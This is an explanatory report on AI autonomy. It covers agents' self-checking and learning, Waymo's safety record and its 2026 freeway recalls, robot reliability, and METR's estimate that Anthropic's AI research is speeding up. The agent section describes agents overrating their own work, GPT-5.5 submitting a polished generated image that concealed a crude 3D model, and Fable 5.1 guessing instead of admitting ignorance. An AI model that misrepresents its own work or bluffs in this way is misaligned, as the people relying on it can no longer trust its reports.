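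Some agents can now keep working for days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. In Anthropic's own tests, it ran loosely defined engineering projects for days and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. These successes show that an agent can stay on task for a long time, but not how often it does, because they leave out the failed runs. A formal proof is also unusually easy to verify.

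### Who checks the work

In the July RLI tests, the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically. Its researchers improved the results by adding a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out.

But an AI critic tends to miss the same things as the AI it checks. The researchers also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as many of the older models' projects as human evaluators did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

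This is because judging such work takes many of the same skills as doing it. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge had to inspect the model in specialist software, which current agents are weak at using. In the calculation above, c is therefore likely to be lowest where the agent makes the most mistakes.

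Companies still keep people in charge of the final check. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant in their production work. Four gave agents limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and had a person verify the output. The twelfth ran several agents together and still needed people to judge whether the results made sense. No interviewee described an agent that completed a stage of the development process on its own. The sample is small, and the interviewees knew more about AI than most, so typical firms may have made less progress in adopting agents.

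Supervised agents can still save a lot of time. At one company, agents that reviewed code cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. But two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check an agent's version line by line. One company under safety regulation required two people to evaluate each code review. As agents produce more, this checking becomes the bottleneck, and making agents faster only adds to the work waiting to be checked.

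### Learning on the job

A new employee can learn from a mistake and do better the next day. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a correction has no lasting effect unless it is saved in notes or instructions that the model will see again. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in an influential piece, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips for social media and help write essays. These short, self-contained language tasks ought to suit a language model, yet the models never became as useful as a human assistant. Patel argues that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their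 failures. On this view, large companies have been slow to reorganise around AI because it lacks this ability, not because their managers are cautious.

Developers have since found partial substitutes. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so earlier systems repeatedly summarised long sessions, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes throughout a session and search the earlier parts of it. Anthropic found that saved notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so newer models seem to make better use of their notes. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of which moment in an interview will interest people.

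Some problems that look like a failure to learn come from a lack of access to what colleagues know, and an agent would still have them even if it remembered and learned as well as a person. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that much of what an agent needed to know was scattered across departments, and that confidentiality rules kept some of it away from the most capable cloud models. One company put its internal documents into a searchable database for its agents, but keeping it up to date as the code changed took substantial work.

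Learning from few examples looked like a clearer weakness until September 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles test this ability because they come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by acting. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on them, while GPT-6 Astra's score was near-perfect. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra also used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, Patel still counted how quickly people master a new video game among their main advantages over AI. The ARC result weakens that claim, though learning a puzzle's rules in one session is easier than becoming good at a job over months.

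### Judging what is worthwhile

Agents do much better at research when someone else has chosen the problem. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, for which Berkeley researchers took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent had five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the papers. But the papers' authors had already found a question worth asking and a way to measure the answer.

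The evidence on choosing between research ideas is much less favourable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near the 50% expected from chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the ranking of the models means little and even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between the models and people is harder to explain by luck, and it fits METR's November finding that none of the new AI tests that models designed were useful.

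Nobody has shown that models can't learn this kind of judgment, but it is hard to train because feedback is slow and experts disagree. Such disagreement seems common, given the 77% estimate for people.

### Admitting ignorance

An unsupervised agent also has to recognise when it does not know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model got wrong instead of declining. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, but a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24% of all questions wrongly.

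Other leading models guess far less. In the firm's October and November tests, the guessing rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So a capable model doesn't have to guess often. A low rate also has a drawback, because an agent that stops at every doubt needs someone nearby to answer its questions.

At work, the more useful skill is asking the right question at the right time. HiL-Bench, a Scale Labs test, measures whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. In October, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. But Muse Wonder was much weaker than Astra at coding, scoring 24.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 to Astra's 42.8%. OpenAI designed Astra to fill in routine gaps by itself, ask when the answer could change the outcome, and wait for the user before consequential decisions. That is a sensible way to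 share the work, but it depends on the person being available.

### Why Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030

Patel still thinks weak learning limits what AI can do in most jobs, but expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at practically everything, by 2030. Patel's explanation is that AI can become good at AI research without being good at most jobs, and that this research could then supply the missing abilities.

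*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) starts from the fact that models improve fastest where success can be measured. AI research has many such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves and how quickly it masters a new game. Methods developed for a narrow purpose also tend to work on many other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel therefore expects AI systems that do AI research, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-7 or GPT-8, to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would have general abilities, as people do.

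Cindy Wu objects that somebody must first turn a vague goal into a measure that models cannot game, which may be most of the work. Patel replies that good general measures already exist. Training data could be another obstacle if improving it requires experts in every field. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training than model design did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other subjects.

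John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks these weaknesses also slow AI research. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that a model can write far more code than a person but doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because its poorer judgment and inability to check its own work well enough slow the rest of the research. How much this matters depends mainly on how much of AI research has a clear score. The TASTE results support Schulman to some extent, but they concern safety proposals, which are harder to score than attempts to make a model more capable.

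### Which gaps have narrowed since 2025

The quality of finished work has improved most. When the RLI launched, evaluators found amateurish work in 46% of failed projects, incomplete work in 36%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 18%. By July 2026, Fable 5 could design an engagement ring that looked convincing at first, though on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still reject it, but the best models' failed work was now closer to professional quality, which helps explain why the automation rate could rise so quickly afterwards.

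AI has improved broadly at written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labour market. They found that AI had improved gradually on many kinds of task at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. Memory within long projects and learning in unfamiliar settings have improved too. Research judgment has not made comparable progress. Fable 5.1 also guesses more than Fable 5 did, which shows that a model can become more knowledgeable without becoming more likely to acknowledge when it lacks an answer.

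Choosing podcast clips was one of the tasks that frustrated Patel in 2025. By September 2026, an advertisement on the podcast's page described an agent that matched Patel's notes to moments in an interview, consulted a file of Patel's preferences and proposed clips for review. In November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but still could not be the podcast's video editor.

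## How close are driverless cars and robots to full autonomy?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, and on city streets they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They still depend on mapped areas and remote staff, and in November 2026 the largest American operator took its cars off freeways because they kept driving into closed lanes. Robots that handle objects are at an earlier stage. In a recent factory trial, a humanoid robot failed about once in 25 attempts, which is too often for it to work unattended.

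### How a driverless taxi service works

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars carry cameras, radar and laser sensors, and an onboard computer identifies what is nearby, predicts how it will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. They are Level 4 vehicles, and their operational design domain is mainly city streets that the company has mapped in advance.

When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it contacts a remote worker, who gives it more information while the car stays in control of the driving. If the car still can't continue, it stops, and someone may have to come and move it. Waymo says remote help is part of the reason it could expand safely, and cites an outside audit that found the practice consistent with industry standards. Waymo's safety data do not show how many rides need human help and are therefore not fully autonomous. Kyle Vogt, then head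 of its rival Cruise, said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

Waymo launches in one city at a time and then expands the area it serves there. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Growth within each city was slow at first and then very fast. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026).

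### Early promises and what followed

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area |
| August 2016: Ford promises a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford had backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022 |
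| April 2019: Elon Musk predicts more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car |

Brin's prediction was only about three years too early for the first public riders, but much further off if "ordinary people" meant most people. Accidents caused some of the delay. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes later shut down.

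In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. With a fleet of about 4,500 cars, that is around 16 rides per car per day. Waymo's total driverless miles rose from just over 220 million in March (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, a pace of about 200 million a year. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so six years after the public launch in Phoenix, Waymo's cars account for roughly one mile in every 16,000.

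Other operators are harder to judge. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026, but the system in the cars it sells still requires an attentive driver. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about half Waymo's rate a year later. Ride counts don't measure safety. To calculate a crash rate, researchers need to know how far the cars drove without a driver. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

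### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its 271.3 million driverless miles. Its cars were in 0.67 such crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That amounts to about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 over the same distance at the human rate.

The benchmark for human drivers combines police crash records with official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and vehicles such as lorries. They count the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. They then raise the number of injury crashes to account for the 32% that police never hear about, and give more weight to the districts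 where Waymo drives most.

The correction for unreported crashes makes only a modest difference, since without it the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to 74%. The weighting by district probably matters much more, at least in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who did not weight by district, found a human rate of 1.27 across the San Francisco urban area, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. The years and boundaries differ too, but a gap that large suggests Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on how it adjusts for location. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi spends much of its time in dense districts where any driver would crash more often.

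Teoh and colleagues also handled unreported crashes differently. Federal rules had required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower.

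That is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though the two methods count both Waymo's crashes and human crashes differently, so the overall result is unlikely to come from a favourable choice of method. Results for single cities and crash types are much less certain. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure was based on only two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo's data showed 84% fewer injury crashes there. In San Francisco, the reduction for crashes of all severities was only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

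A more serious objection is that Waymo's cars and human drivers face different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also down by 82%. This resolves most of the concern about empty cars but not the one about weather, because none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

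Streetsblog USA argues that human drivers set too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right baseline for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces a typical car, but it cannot show whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and note that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a service safe.

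### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles provide little evidence about them. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). A company with no deaths can be 95% confident that its rate is below r once that chance has fallen to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers it in about 16 months. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety agency, put the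 rate at 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), was 0.99, which gives 303 million.

Waymo's total is therefore close to the threshold, but the formula applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. With one death, the required distance rises to about 4.7/r, or 435 million miles.

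The national rate also covers many roads unlike those Waymo drives on, and it counts deaths, while Waymo's data count vehicles in crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figures allow a closer comparison. They found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

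Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. If only one of them was fatal, the chance of so few fatal crashes at the human rate would be about 2%. If all three were fatal, the chance would be about 15%, which is too high to rule out luck. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

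Measuring a small improvement takes even longer. Suppose human drivers would cause N deaths over some distance and driverless cars would cause 20% fewer. The difference is 0.2N, and chance alone typically moves the driverless count by about √(0.8N). For 95% confidence, the difference must be about 1.645 times that variation, so N must be about 54, the number of deaths human drivers would cause in roughly 5 billion miles. That matches RAND's figure as given in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The paper argues that this kind of calculation is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for counts from zero to ten. If driverless cars prevent most deaths, far fewer miles are needed.

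These totals also combine every version of Waymo's software since the service began. A new version, or a new type of road, starts with almost no record of its own.

### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo leaves freeways out of its crash comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, freeway rides were available in five of the company's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On these freeways, the cars repeatedly failed to stay out of closed lanes, which most drivers find easy to do.

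Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction. In June it recalled its fleet to change the software. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 such incidents, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars driving past signs marking a closed ramp. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the rides were returning by late July.

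The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites company documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5. The next day, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo tried to overtake them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

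On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department complained that an incident on Route 101 had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Before the cars may return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can recognise and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order applied only to California, but within a week Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide, while continuing its service on city streets.

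Waymo announced two recalls on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had fixed that software before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and on November 30 Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

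Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so the 11 autumn incidents would be missing from its crash statistics even if those statistics covered freeways. Such statistics don't count a car that enters a work zone at speed and happens to miss everyone. The regulator's judgment could differ so much from the company's data because the regulator did not need to estimate the crash rate to decide that cars should not be driving among construction workers.

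The return of the problem after June also shows how hard it is to fix unusual situations one by one. Crews close lanes with different arrangements of cones, signs, vehicles and people, and software that handled earlier closures may fail at the next. Because every car runs similar software, a weakness can appear anywhere in the fleet, but Waymo can also correct thousands of cars with one update, as it did for the hand signals. When no correction is ready, a Level 4 operator can stop driving on some roads and continue on the rest.

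### Robots in factories and homes

A factory makes a robot's job easier, roughly as mapped streets do for a driverless car, because the owner controls the layout, the lighting and who may come close. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and each time somebody might have to pick up a part or restart the line. To fail only once a shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%.

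General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Simulated motors do not wear out and simulated falls break nothing, so the result is better evidence about planning and control than about whether a physical robot could do the same work all day.

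Homes are harder because each one is different and nobody prepares it for the machine. In April 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had not been part of its training, although it often made mistakes. A robot in a home also needs a safe way to stop. A car in difficulty can usually brake and wait, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing and may fall on someone if it loses power. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

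Robots also have much less training data than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. One of the largest collections of robot data announced that year, from the start-up Generalist AI, contained 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. Much robot data comes from people who guide a machine through a task, so an hour of data can take an hour of someone's work. Simulations and videos of people require less labor, but simulations reproduce contact between objects imperfectly, and videos do not record how hard a person is gripping. Robots at work could collect data as Waymo's cars do, but a company must first build robots good enough for customers to use.

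The missing touch information matters most for hands. Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and argues that robots trained on video alone will not become dexterous. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that a robot can do some useful handling without anything close to a human sense of touch. Tasks like buttoning a child's coat or finding keys at the bottom of a bag depend much more on touch.

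Robot hands and arms also wear out. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of operation. The forearm failed most often because it packs many joints and moving cables into a small space. A person working 40 hours a week would reach 1,250 hours in about 31 weeks, so a robot meant to last for years must survive many times that much use.

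Price is a relatively small obstacle to using humanoid robots. In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree advertised a small humanoid for $5,900, and 1X offered its household robot NEO for $20,000. Spread over five years, NEO's price comes to $4,000 a year, far less than a full-time wage. But 1X planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it could not do, and paying them adds a cost that rises with the number of failures.

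Production would limit the spread of even a reliable robot. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, manufacturers would ship about 416,000 in 2030 and about 820,000 in total from 2025 through 2030, or one for every 10,000 people.

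## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to reach human level soon?

AI is already speeding up its own development. By the best outside estimate, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers, and AI is probably the main cause. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, someone who had expected human-level AI in twenty years would now expect it in ten. Reaching it in two or three years would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and researchers disagree about whether that will happen.

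Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, is the strongest argument for human-level AI arriving very soon. An AI company can use its own computers to run AI systems that do research, then put their discoveries straight into its next model, without the physical trials, customers and permits that robots and driverless cars need.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment and did not try out the unreleased models itself.

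METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The team was not unanimous, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

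When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Evidence from unreleased models makes it more likely that the change in trend is lasting. Based on public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models released to staff since then continue the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

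METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone.

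Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR had more reason than Anthropic to be impartial, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

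The result surprised several people who study this closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. Those forecasts may have been too low, but they are also a reason to consider the lower half of METR's range.

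### How much of the research Claude does

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude's share of code contributions exceeded 90% in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

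IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a second measure, which covers all research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

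In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. The rise is striking, but an AI's rating of its own developer's use of AI is weak evidence. METR's interviews support the finding that no work was fully autonomous. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

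Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Overall progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

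During 2026, Anthropic has described itself as increasingly close to the threshold. In April, it called the acceleration "well short" of a doubling. In August, it put the speed-up below 2x in its public risk report, but wrote in the private version that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

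Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That is a natural reading if overall progress has doubled and AI is the main reason, but if only the part caused by AI counts, a speed-up of 1.7 times falls slightly short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date, finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

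### From faster code to faster research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, plan and wait for results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, estimates the difference with a standard economic formula. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor M, then total output has grown by

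U = M^β

If half of research time goes to coding, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. This assumes that AI helps only with coding and that the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa found that this estimate barely changes if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other, but this holds only when code output has grown about sevenfold or eightfold.

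Each line of the new code is probably less useful. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, developers seemed to write about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate was rough. Correcting for this alone lowers Kwa's figure to around 2. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as one that draws a diagram of every task in a project.

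The same formula gives 6.7 for Anthropic's newer figure of 45 times as much code. If code and other work are poor substitutes for each other, the result is only about 3.7, and each hour of coding would have to produce about 550 times as much as before. A speed-up that large is hard to believe, so much of the extra code probably adds little to research.

Speeding up researchers speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute for experiments. Greenblatt has suggested weighting labour and compute at 0.55 and 0.45. With those weights and the same amount of compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling the pace of research and development would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast.

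Cotra estimates a much higher requirement, with research labour having to increase about tenfold for overall progress to double. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments are equally important to that work, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to around ten times. Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, which would be far more useful than having ten times as many staff.

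In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. The match with Cotra's figure is weaker support than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and developers in its earlier trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and overly coarse questions.

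In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. Code output suggests a speed-up of two to seven times by autumn, depending on the quarter and the corrections used. That acceleration is real, but smaller than what would double overall progress in Cotra's model. Either AI also helps a great deal with work other than coding, or factors such as hiring explain more of the change, or progress has sped up by less than a factor of two.

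### When improvements compound

Whether the acceleration reinforces itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed set of chips. Software efficiency measures how much useful work those chips can do, so doubling it lets a company run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

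To double efficiency once, the researchers must raise their cumulative effort by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the time needed grows by only half that factor:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work.

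| r | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16 and 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months | 4.4 years |

The times in the table also depend on the starting pace. If the first doubling took three months instead of twelve, each would be a quarter as long. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if software gains can sustain themselves.

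The value of r is uncertain, partly because research effort is hard to measure. The best data may be the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish. METR's doubled pace does not establish the value of r either, because progress speeds up at any value of r when AI first takes over a large share of research and the workforce suddenly grows. Only the later doublings show whether the gain keeps growing or fades.

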